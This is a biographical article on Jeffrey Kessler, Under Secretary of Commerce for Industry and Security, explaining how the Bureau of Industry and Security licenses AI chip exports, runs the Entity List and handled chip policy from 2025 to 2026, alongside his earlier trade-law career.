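# Jeffrey Kessler: from trade lawyer to head of US export controls

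## The office Kessler holds and what it controls

Jeffrey I. Kessler is an American trade lawyer who has served since March 2025 as Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security. In that post he runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes, administers and enforces controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. These exports include machine tools, encryption software and, most contentiously in recent years, the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models.

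Developers train a large model on thousands of such chips at once, and American firms, Nvidia above all, design most of the best ones. Whoever decides which foreign buyers may have them therefore has a good deal of say over who can build advanced AI. In the United States that is BIS. The bureau set out its reasons for caution in a rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026): with enough computing power, a foreign company could train models that support military and intelligence work, from weapons development to cyber-espionage. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" in the rule where most people would write AI, because of an executive order on the wording.)

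Kessler, who had held another Commerce post in the first Trump administration, took the oath on 13 March 2025, according to the speaker biography in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*. He was still in office at the start of December 2026. On 3 December, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had accused him of helping Nvidia evade export controls and of ignoring smuggling. The Commerce Department disputed this and said that Kessler had made the controls stronger than ever. It also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "has full confidence" in his leadership of the bureau, as quoted in Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026).

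### How BIS licenses an export

BIS gets its authority over exports from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a 2018 law, and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations. Most goods leave the United States without an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Exporters are responsible for determining whether a sale requires one because of the item, the destination, the buyer or the use.

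Suppose a server maker in Texas has an order for 200 AI servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, from a data centre operator in Johor, Malaysia. The operator is Malaysian-owned and plans to rent half of the servers to an internet company based in Shenzhen.

The Texas firm first classifies the servers by finding their number on the US control list. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS, which commits to answering within 14 calendar days, but H100 servers are easy to classify.

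Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have also needed a licence to go to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS added the five countries because it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion there, meaning that someone would reroute the chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. The requirement does not cover buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. The Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence to bring the servers into Johor, while an American cloud company could bring in the same servers without needing one because of the destination.

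The exporter also has to check who the buyer is. Exporters have long needed a licence to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in what the regulations call Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The rule applies wherever the company's building is, so a Malaysian firm with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. The Johor operator does not trigger this requirement because its owners are local.

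Its tenant is the bigger problem. The November rule added a control on use, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An exporter needs a licence, whatever the destination country, if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or the D:5 countries. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 1,979 × 8, or some 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, a modest cluster by the standards of the leading AI companies.

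The Shenzhen company's half of the 1,600-chip Johor order has a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so the Texas firm needs a licence on this ground too. If the tenant took only 700 chips, the total would drop to about 11.1 million, under the limit. Morrison Foerster note that computing power across linked data centres counts together, so the operator could not avoid the limit by splitting the tenant between two networked sites. One large exception covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. A server maker in Texas will find it hard to check whether a tenant uses its rented chips only for that kind of work.

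Once the firm applies and BIS registers the application, BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives officials 90 calendar days to decide the case or send it to the president. BIS can decide some cases alone, and under the regulations it must do so as far as possible. It refers others to the departments with an interest in them. BIS lists regional stability among the State Department's main concerns, which is one of the grounds on which the United States controls AI chips. The Defense and Energy departments also review applications, and the Justice Department has an interest in those that involve encryption or wiretapping equipment. The November rule sets no presumption either way for data centres with Chinese customers, so officials are to judge those applications case by case.

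If the departments disagree, for example if Commerce would approve the Johor sale with conditions and Defense would refuse it, the case goes to an interagency body. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the process. The chair hears the recommendations and anything the applicant wants to say in person, and then decides. There is no vote at this stage. The decision comes on average within 14 days of the deadline for the agencies' views, and a department that disagrees has five days to appeal.

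The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) sets out the next two stages. A more senior group, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, settles the matter by majority vote within 11 days of receiving the request. The head of a department that loses the vote then has five days to appeal to the Commerce Secretary, as chair of the Export Administration Review Board. After the board, the only remaining appeal is to the president. Each appeal requires a more senior official to spend time on one shipment, which presumably keeps most disputes at the lower levels.

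If the answer is no, the Texas firm can appeal to the under secretary. BIS's *Part 756* allows anyone "directly and adversely affected" by most kinds of BIS action to ask him to reconsider it. The appeal must reach him within 45 days of the date on the refusal. An older text of the same provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appeal from an administrative action*, requires him to answer in writing, with reasons and within a reasonable time, and makes his decision final. The refusal stays in force during the appeal unless he agrees to suspend it.

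If BIS grants the licence, the servers can ship, but they remain subject to the controls. Suppose the Johor operator had no Chinese tenant when it bought the machines, then signed the Shenzhen company a year later. The change of use would itself need a licence, and this time the operator would have to apply. Morrison Foerster points out that the duty falls on whoever holds the chips by then, even someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. The rule took effect immediately because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which applies before the agency has considered public comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The same document formally repealed the AI diffusion rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for chips,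 which BIS had never enforced.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

Licensing deals with one sale at a time, but the Entity List lets BIS control all of a particular company's purchases of specified US items. Suppliers to a listed foreign party need a licence for those items, and exemptions are mostly unavailable. If the Johor operator were listed, the Texas firm would have to apply for a licence even for some much more ordinary equipment.

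A committee decides which companies go on the list. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* names its members as the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Commerce chairs the committee, and any member may propose a company. Adding a company takes a majority vote. Removing one, or changing the terms of its listing, takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely. A listed company can ask the chair in writing to remove it. After a vote, BIS publishes a rule that amends the list, and exporters must follow the published list.

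That last step became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company and a significant customer of Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted it on the list for months. "But Commerce has the pen, Commerce BIS has the pen," he said, as quoted in *Nvidia scandal deals blow to Trump's tariff strategy* (Mollman, 2026). Five days later, the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Lutnick and Kessler for a briefing on the company, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*.

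Bessent's complaint only partly fits the written procedure. The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee. The other three do, if the Treasury is sitting, and three votes out of five are a majority. Without the Treasury, they have only two out of four, which is not a majority. So Commerce may have been delaying a listing that it lacked the votes to stop, or the listing may never have had a majority, or nobody may have called a vote. Bessent did not say which. The regulations also leave some room for exceptions. The supplement gives the committee "all decisions" on the list, while BIS says in the main text that the committee "generally" makes them. A majority vote has no effect on exporters until BIS publishes the result, and whoever runs BIS is well placed to speed up or delay publication.

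### Tariffs and connected cars

Two of Kessler's other powers concern imports. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the president may restrict imports that threaten national security, but only after a Commerce Department investigation, which BIS carries out. The department has 270 days to report, and the president then has 90 days to decide whether he agrees. The best-known cases in Trump's first term were steel and aluminium. Kessler (2026) said in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared testimony to Mast's committee that July, that BIS had opened more than a dozen investigations in the second term. He listed tariffs on steel, aluminium, copper, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, cars, trucks and lumber, with more sectors under study.

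Semiconductors are on that list, so the bureau that restricts chip exports also supplies the legal groundwork for tariffs on chip imports. Kessler credited the tariffs with a "manufacturing renaissance" and hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment. He said this while asking Congress for more money for the programme. He named the industries that were building factories but did not try to separate the effect of the tariffs from other reasons companies might have to build.

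The second power rests on the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules. Unlike export controls, which keep American technology away from rivals, these rules let Commerce bar technology linked to foreign adversaries from American supply chains, because someone might use it in American products to spy or do damage. An office within BIS applies the rules, which stem from a 2019 executive order rather than ECRA.

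Cars are the main example so far. A modern car is online most of the time, has cameras and microphones, and records where it has been. The Biden administration completed the Connected Vehicles Rule in January 2025, and Kessler's bureau now enforces it. The rule bans software from foreign adversaries in US passenger vehicles starting with model year 2027, and connected hardware starting with model year 2030, because carmakers need much longer to replace parts than software. Kessler told the committee that several car companies, which he did not name, had decided after talks with BIS to remove such technology from the vehicles they sell in America. The office focused mostly on the rule in mid-2026. Kessler expected the work to become routine in time, and said BIS would then consider similar rules for other industries.

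### Where the under secretary's authority ends

Kessler answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president, and one of those two makes the final decision on most large questions. The president imposes the Section 232 tariffs. The Secretary chairs the board that hears the most serious licence disputes. Under the November rule, the Secretary may also add countries to the five that now need licences for AI chips, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce has one vote on Entity List decisions.

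The regulations give the under secretary no role in ordinary licence cases until somebody appeals. Licensing staff handle the applications, and disputes go up through the committees. This arrangement does not stop the head of the bureau from looking at applications before his staff decide them, and how far Kessler has done so became one of the arguments about his tenure. If he made the original decision to refuse a licence, a company that appeals to him does not get a second opinion.

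He does not always control what BIS publishes, either. In November 2026 the bureau issued the year's most important chip rule, on remote access, two days after Bessent complained about who was doing the drafting. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, but BIS did so here and was left to enforce the rule.

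## From trade lawyer to Under Secretary, 2011 to 2025

Before he ran export controls, Kessler spent most of his career on the trade law that governs imports. He studied philosophy and classics at Yale and philosophy at the University of Chicago, then earned degrees in law and economics at Stanford in 2010. In 2011 he joined WilmerHale, a large American law firm.

### Trade law at WilmerHale

Some of his best-known work there concerned disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Only governments can bring these cases, but companies with a lot at stake often hire lawyers to help with them. The United States and the European Union spent more than fifteen years accusing each other of illegally subsidising Boeing and Airbus, and the WTO ruled against both. Law360's *Rising Star* (2022) describes Kessler as a lead adviser to Boeing in the dispute. Legal 500's *Mr Jeffrey Kessler*, a profile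 in a directory of lawyers, mentions the follow-up cases about whether each side had removed the subsidies after losing, as well as disputes over import restrictions in Argentina and taxes in Brazil.

His other main clients were American manufacturers seeking duties on competing imports, and companies and industry associations that wanted help with Chinese trade barriers. His work on China is closer to what he does now. Many of the clients he advised on it depended on their intellectual property, and the advice covered China's subsidies, its demands that foreign firms hand over technology, and technical standards that it justified on national security grounds.

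President Trump had picked Kessler for the Commerce Department by November 2017, and the Senate Finance Committee heard from him in June 2018. The full Senate confirmed him unanimously on 3 April 2019. He took office on 11 April, according to the Federalist Society's *Jeffrey Kessler*.

### Dumping, subsidies and the 2019 to 2021 post

As Assistant Secretary for Enforcement and Compliance, Kessler ran a 360-person office that handles two kinds of extra import duties. Antidumping duties offset unfairly low prices, and countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies.

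Suppose a foreign company sells a pump for $100 at home and $80 in the United States, after adjusting for things like freight. Commerce divides the $20 difference by the American price to get a dumping margin of 25%. A 25% duty on an $80 pump is $20, so the importer pays $100 in total. The calculation is usually harder and more open to argument for Chinese goods, because Commerce generally treats China's domestic prices as unreliable and estimates what the pump should cost using prices from another country.

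A countervailing duty works in a similar way, except that Commerce measures how much help the producer got from its government. If grants and cheap loans come to $4 for every $80 pump, the duty is 5%. In both kinds of case, a separate agency, the US International Trade Commission, decides whether the imports harm an American industry or threaten to. Duties follow only if both agencies find against the imports.

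According to Legal 500, Commerce opened a record 104 new investigations in a single fiscal year during Kessler's tenure. Most investigations begin with a petition from American producers, and Commerce has to open one if the petition meets the legal requirements, so the record depended heavily on how many companies applied and was only partly Kessler's doing. He had more choice over cases that Commerce opened on its own initiative. His office did this several times to stop circumvention, in which a company avoids a duty by, for example, sending parts to a third country for light assembly.

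Some cases lead to suspension agreements instead of duties. The foreign producers or their government promise to raise prices or limit shipments, and Commerce stops its investigation for as long as they keep the promise. When Kessler returned to WilmerHale, the firm credited him with renegotiating a series of these agreements (WilmerHale, 2021). The best known from his time in office covered Mexican tomatoes and Russian uranium.

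The tomato dispute began in 1996, when growers in Florida and elsewhere accused Mexican growers of dumping, and a series of agreements had kept the case on hold since then. In May 2019, a month after Kessler started, Commerce pulled out of the latest one, and importers began paying deposits of about 17.5% in case duties followed. The two sides signed a new agreement that September. It set minimum prices and required American inspectors to check many of the shipments near the border, because buyers could get refunds for bad tomatoes, which might take the real price below the minimum. Importers opposed the inspections, warning of delays for a product that spoils quickly. The agreement lasted until July 2025, when Commerce ended it and imposed a duty of about 17%. Kessler was back in the department by then, but at BIS, which does not handle dumping cases.

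The uranium agreement dated from 1992 and was due to expire at the end of 2020. American uranium producers feared a flood of cheap Russian supply, while power companies wanted to keep buying from Russia. In October 2020, the two governments agreed to extend the limits to 2040 and reduce Russia's share of American demand for uranium enrichment from about 20% to an average of about 17%, with a ceiling of 15% from 2028. In 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine, Congress banned Russian enriched uranium, though it allowed waivers until 2028. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, announced both deals, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the bargaining Kessler did himself.

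Probably the most original decision of his tenure was a February 2020 rule that let Commerce treat an undervalued foreign currency as a subsidy. If a government holds its currency at 21 to the dollar when it ought to trade at 20, an exporter who earns $100 in America gets 2,100 units at home instead of 2,000, and Commerce can count the extra 100 as a subsidy. Under the rule, Commerce asks the Treasury whether the currency is undervalued and why.

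Critics said this stretched the law. Countervailing duties are supposed to apply to subsidies for particular companies or industries, and an undervalued currency helps every exporter. Commerce replied that businesses that trade goods internationally could count as a distinct group. It applied this reasoning in November 2020 in a preliminary decision on car tyres from Vietnam, after the Treasury found the Vietnamese currency undervalued by nearly 5%. According to Kessler's later official biography, on the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's page *Jeffrey Kessler*, he played a "key role" in the administration's actions on currency and in the monitoring of steel and aluminium imports.

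Kessler's office also helped to evaluate companies' requests for exemption from the first-term steel and aluminium tariffs, and this work drew criticism in 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called him "integral" to the process. She quoted a 2018 review, from before Kessler arrived, in which the department's inspector general found the process "neither transparent nor objective". She also cited a 2021 report that found the lack of transparency had continued.

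In his written reply, Kessler said that he "did not encounter rampant corruption" in the process. He said that colleagues had worked hard to make it fairer and more transparent and that, as he understood it, the Biden administration had kept the system. He answered the charge of corruption better than the charge of poor transparency, because people can work hard on a process and still leave it opaque, and the next administration's decision to keep it does not show that it worked well.

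### Private practice again, and the clients he disclosed

WilmerHale announced Kessler's return as a partner on 21 January 2021, the day after Trump left office. He went back to representing American manufacturers in cases on fertiliser, softwood lumber, chemicals and plastics. He represented Mosaic, a phosphate fertiliser company, in litigation over countervailing duties on imports from Morocco and Russia.

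He also gave companies "strategic advice on reducing exposure to China" and helped them diversify their supply chains, according to his opening statement to the Banking Committee (Kessler 2025, *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*). According to Legal 500, he worked on problems facing companies that do business in both the United States and China, including American tariffs on Chinese goods, the ban on products made with forced labour in Xinjiang, and proposals to restrict American investment abroad. ExecutiveGov's *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security* adds export controls. Export controls seem to have been a fairly small part of his practice, which was mostly in imports and trade disputes.

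The financial disclosure he filed for the 2025 post shows who some of these clients were. According to ProPublica's *Jeffrey Kessler*, which reproduces the data, he reported a partnership share of $2.3 million and 53 clients. Officials have to name each source that paid them more than $5,000 in a year. Several of the clients had an obvious interest in what BIS does:

| Client | Connection with the work of BIS |
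|---|---|
| Intel, Broadcom | Design chips, and Intel also manufactures them |
| Cisco | Sells networking equipment, including for data centres |
| Meta | Buys AI chips on a huge scale |
| Boeing, Honeywell | Export aircraft and aerospace technology |
| Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Runs the export controls of a country that makes important chipmaking equipment |

Nvidia, the company at the centre of the later arguments about his record, was not among the clients he disclosed. The disclosure describes all the work as legal services, so his work for Intel could have been advice on chip exports or on something unrelated. It does show that his recent clients included companies with a lot to gain or lose from BIS decisions.

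Most of his financial ties to WilmerHale were due to end when he left. The firm was to pay his remaining share of the profits and return his capital before he took up the post, and to pay out his pension within two months of his departure. He could stay in its retirement savings plan, but the firm would make no new contributions. The disclosure also lists shares worth at most $15,000 in Dell, which sells AI servers.

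Warren asked him to stay out of any matter involving former employers or clients for four years. He did not agree, but said he would obey the ethics laws and take advice from the department's lawyers on when to step aside. She also asked him to promise that, for four years after leaving, he would not take money from any company BIS regulates. He replied that BIS "regulates virtually every industry" and that he would follow the existing legal restrictions. He has a point, since a ban that broad could have ruled out most private legal work, but the argument is weaker against the narrower ban Warren proposed in a separate question, which covered only companies he had dealt with personally.

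### The 2025 nomination

News outlets reported before the inauguration that Trump wanted Kessler for BIS. A Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *Trump eyes Washington trade lawyer for key China post at Commerce Department*, described the outgoing under secretary, Alan Estevez, as a former Pentagon official. The Senate received Kessler's nomination on 3 February 2025, and the Banking Committee held its hearing on 27 February.

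In his opening statement, Kessler promised to make full use of the powers Congress had given BIS. He wanted strong enforcement to give companies a reason to follow the rules, but he also wanted rules that were not "overly complex" and did not unduly burden American businesses. He also wanted to work with allies. At the hearing he called for "muscular enforcement", as quoted in Mondaq's *Senate Confirms New Leader of BIS*, and said he aimed to give the bureau enough staff for it.

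These aims can conflict. Simple rules are easier for companies to follow, but they tend to leave gaps that smugglers can use, and regulators usually close gaps by making the rules more complicated. Working with allies can also be difficult. Warren asked whether the United States should use tariffs to press other countries to stop selling China what American companies could not. Kessler said yes, but that diplomacy would come first and he would consider tariffs and other pressure if enough was at stake. He was also willing to act alone in some cases, such as when no foreign supplier could replace the American product.

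#### What he told Warren about AI chips

In her letter, sent the day before the hearing, Warren pressed Kessler hard on chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had recently surprised many Americans with the quality of its models. Warren wanted BIS to crack down on smuggling and restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market that was less capable than Nvidia's best but still good at running AI models. She also wanted him to strengthen the AI diffusion rule and keep its worldwide licence requirement.

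He made it fairly clear that he would not do the last of these. He wrote that America should use export controls to stay ahead in AI and to keep the most advanced technology from its adversaries, but that he had "concerns about the AI Diffusion Rule". He intended to look for "more effective, less burdensome" alternatives but did not say what they would be.

Several of his other answers also concern questions that BIS would have to decide later:

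- Warren asked him to keep a requirement that American companies hold half of their computing power in the United States. Kessler favoured policies that "incentivize" companies to build there, but did not commit to the 50% figure.
- On Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, she asked for a rigorous review that weighed the commercial rewards against the risks to American leadership. He said that all licence applications should get a rigorous and objective review, which commits him to very little about the Gulf in particular.
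- She wanted to know whether a Chinese company should be able to log into a computer in America and use software that it could not legally import. He promised to review what BIS had done about remote access and consider whether to do more.
- She asked for updates to the chip controls at least once a year. He agreed to a "regular" schedule.

Kessler gave a much firmer answer about China's leader, Xi Jinping. Warren asked whether he would under any circumstances take a company off the Entity List, or relax controls on a technology like semiconductors, at Xi's behest, and he answered "No." Under that wording, an official could still relax a control as part of a wider trade deal and argue that he was doing it for American reasons, even if Xi had asked for it.

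#### Huawei and the promise to review

Warren also asked whether the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC had broken American law by producing 7-nanometre chips with American technology. Huawei designs phones and AI chips, and SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker. Washington had wanted to keep SMIC from making chips this advanced. Kessler declined to prejudge the case but promised to review it, along with any licences the two companies still had.

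Another BIS nominee, David Peters, was more direct that summer, answering "Yes" to a similar question, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Advanced by Senate Panel Commits to Vigorous Enforcement* (2025). Kessler's caution is easy to defend, because he would run the agency that had to judge the evidence, and a lawyer would naturally avoid announcing the verdict first. But the same argument applies to Peters, who was nominated for a job in enforcement.

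Kessler answered more than ten of Warren's questions by promising a review, including questions about the rerouting of goods to Russia, the number of BIS agents abroad and whether the bureau had enough technical experts. Nominees often answer this way because they have not yet seen the agency's files and do not want to give senators a reason to vote against them, but it makes his promises hard to test. When Warren asked for a report within 180 days on the tools and resources BIS needed to catch violators, Kessler said only that he would "welcome the opportunity to consult" the committee.

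Kessler wrote that BIS should "aggressively" use its power under the ICTS rules on foreign technology in American supply chains. As far as he knew, it had completed only one investigation, into antivirus software, since the regulations appeared in January 2021. He also thought export controls had already worked in at least one case. In his view, the first Trump administration had slowed China's chip industry by restricting its access to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

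#### The vote

The committee approved him along party lines on 6 March. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, argued that Kessler would be "pivotal in countering the Chinese Communist Party", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banking Committee Advances Key Economic, Financial Regulator Nominees* (2025). The full Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 45 on 13 March. The vote to end debate earlier that day had the same result, according to Congress.wiki's *Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security*.

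Six years earlier, no one had voted against him. Kessler was not the only reason for the change. BIS is far more prominent than the office he ran in 2019, and relations between the parties had worsened. Warren's letter welcomed tariffs as a tool and acknowledged broad support in both parties for a stronger BIS. Many of her objections were to Trump, whom she accused of trading away export controls in his first term while seeking deals with Xi. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least one senator from outside the party must have voted for Kessler.

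He took the oath the same day, though some accounts give 20 March as his start date. Mondaq reported that BIS appeared to have stopped processing licence applications the month before and had not officially explained why.

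## Rules on AI chips, 2025 to 2026

When Kessler took over BIS, he had two months to decide what to do about the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration had published it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and exporters had to comply from 15 May.

### What the diffusion rule would have done

Earlier chip controls applied mainly to China and other countries that the US government distrusted. The new rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based.

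Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy the chips without applying for a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau stayed under the existing strict rules. Every other country went into a middle group, with a limit on how much computing power it could import.

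That limit was 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, this comes to some 50,000 H100s. Small orders and companies with special security approval had separate limits:

| What a middle-group country could receive | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| The whole country, under ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
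| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved data centre company, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The last limit applied separately to each approved company in each country, and chips counted under it did not count towards the national total. BIS set it to keep these companies' clusters about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models. A middle-group country could therefore get far more than 50,000 chips if its data centre companies accepted American security conditions, and BIS hoped the low national limit would encourage them to do so.

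American cloud companies could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, the requirement Warren had asked Kessler to preserve. They could put no more than 7% of the total in any one middle-group country.

The rule also added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy of it. Companies would have needed permission to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, because a thief who copies them can send them anywhere instantly. The control did not cover models whose developers publish the weights, and foreign customers could still use closed models over the internet.

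### Kessler's decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler told his enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. In a statement in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), he promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, and called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement but gave no date.

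BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. It warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend AI chips, and about the possible consequences of letting Chinese companies train or run AI models on American chips. It also explained how to spot the tactics smugglers use to divert American chips.

The announcement left the rule in the regulations, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. The Biden rule had moved an older requirement, covering sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, into the section that BIS was no longer enforcing. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the older requirement still applied, as Wise, Leonard and Young explain in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The same guidance said that legitimate data centre operators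 could, for the time being, keep using chips they already had. According to Legis1, a congressional news service, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler on this point at a hearing that July, because it seemed to let Chinese companies keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips even if they had got them through smuggling or loopholes.

### Were country limits a good idea?

Checks on individual buyers can fail, which is the main reason to limit whole countries. In the rule, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. A front company in Malaysia might pass a licence review, but the country limit would have held all such companies there to a combined total of about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences. Smugglers could have avoided the limit by spreading their purchases among many small buyers,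 each ordering fewer than 1,700 chips a year.

The limits would also have kept the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries, where BIS thought theft and misuse were less likely. BIS wanted time to understand the risks of each new generation of models and develop safety measures before the most advanced models spread worldwide.

Opponents argued that the rule was a heavy burden on friendly countries. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle group, and India and Iceland had the same default limit despite their difference in size. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the rule a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that had replaced simple restrictions on China and a few other countries. Opponents also worried that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones.

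Kessler's testimony suggests that this last danger was small at the time. On 12 June 2025, a month after he dropped the rule, he told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. That would have left very few for Poland or India. He also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and "catching up quickly".

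A year later, Huawei was still far behind. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. The argument about Chinese suppliers is stronger in the long term. A government planning data centres for the 2030s might well hesitate to depend on a country that had tried to ration its chips.

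Kessler has spoken publicly about AI mostly in terms of this competition and of selling American technology to friendly countries. In his statements in BIS's chip announcements, he does not discuss AI safety or the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI systems.

### Case-by-case licences and the Gulf

Without country limits, BIS had to decide how many chips individual buyers in the Gulf could have. Trump toured the region the week Kessler dropped the rule, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed a framework for cooperation on AI that month.

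Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties for part of Trump's first term, has defended the new approach. In a Bloomberg story republished as TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, she praised Kessler for replacing country limits with stricter, confidential conditions on individual licences, such as those agreed with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. She said this had "threaded the needle in such a beautiful way". She has known Kessler for more than a decade and is a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, which advises companies on export controls.

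BIS can demand more of a single buyer than it can of a whole country under a general rule. It can set conditions on who uses and who guards a data centre, and adjust them to the risk. But because the conditions are confidential, people outside the government cannot check whether they are strict. This approach also depends much more on BIS examining every buyer carefully, and it does not by itself cap how much computing power a country accumulates.

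The Commerce Department tried to write a general replacement for the diffusion rule. By spring 2026 it had withdrawn its latest attempt, so companies had to rely on individual licences and guidance.

In July 2026, BIS eased export controls much further for the UAE. It moved the country into a group of close allies and partners, which made many military and dual-use goods easier to export there. It also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a licence. BIS cited the country's support for American military operations and its commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investment with investment in American data centres.

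Under the diffusion rule, the UAE would have been in the middle group. The approved buyers were no longer subject to the case-by-case licensing that Nikakhtar had praised a few months earlier, or to the routine review of each sale that comes with it. The announcement presents the chip approvals as part of the 2025 framework between the two governments and does not quote Kessler.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200 in China

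Trump was even more prominent in the decisions about China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which halted sales. This was close to what Warren had wanted, but the administration reversed course in July. In August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had negotiated the figure himself with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

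On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much better chip. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory, which helps with large models. BIS put the decision into effect five weeks later with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials, who had previously worked from a presumption of refusing such sales, would now judge each application on its merits.

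According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), the change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, while Nvidia's top Blackwell chips are well above the first. Applicants have to meet several conditions:

- A manufacturer may send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Americans have bought 400,000 H200s, China can have 200,000.
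- The sales must not take production capacity away from American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, partly to stop unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States.

The easier policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China directly from other countries. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the administration charges a 25% tariff when they enter the United States.

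Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional committees that write tax law, attacked this arrangement in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They called it an apparently unconstitutional export tax, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and accused Trump of disguising it as a national security tariff. The tariff's legal basis was Section 232, so Kessler's bureau handled the import investigation as well as the export licences, though it was Trump who decided to allow the sales.

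Kessler defended the H200 sales in BIS's January announcement, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". But Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, told a House hearing that month that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

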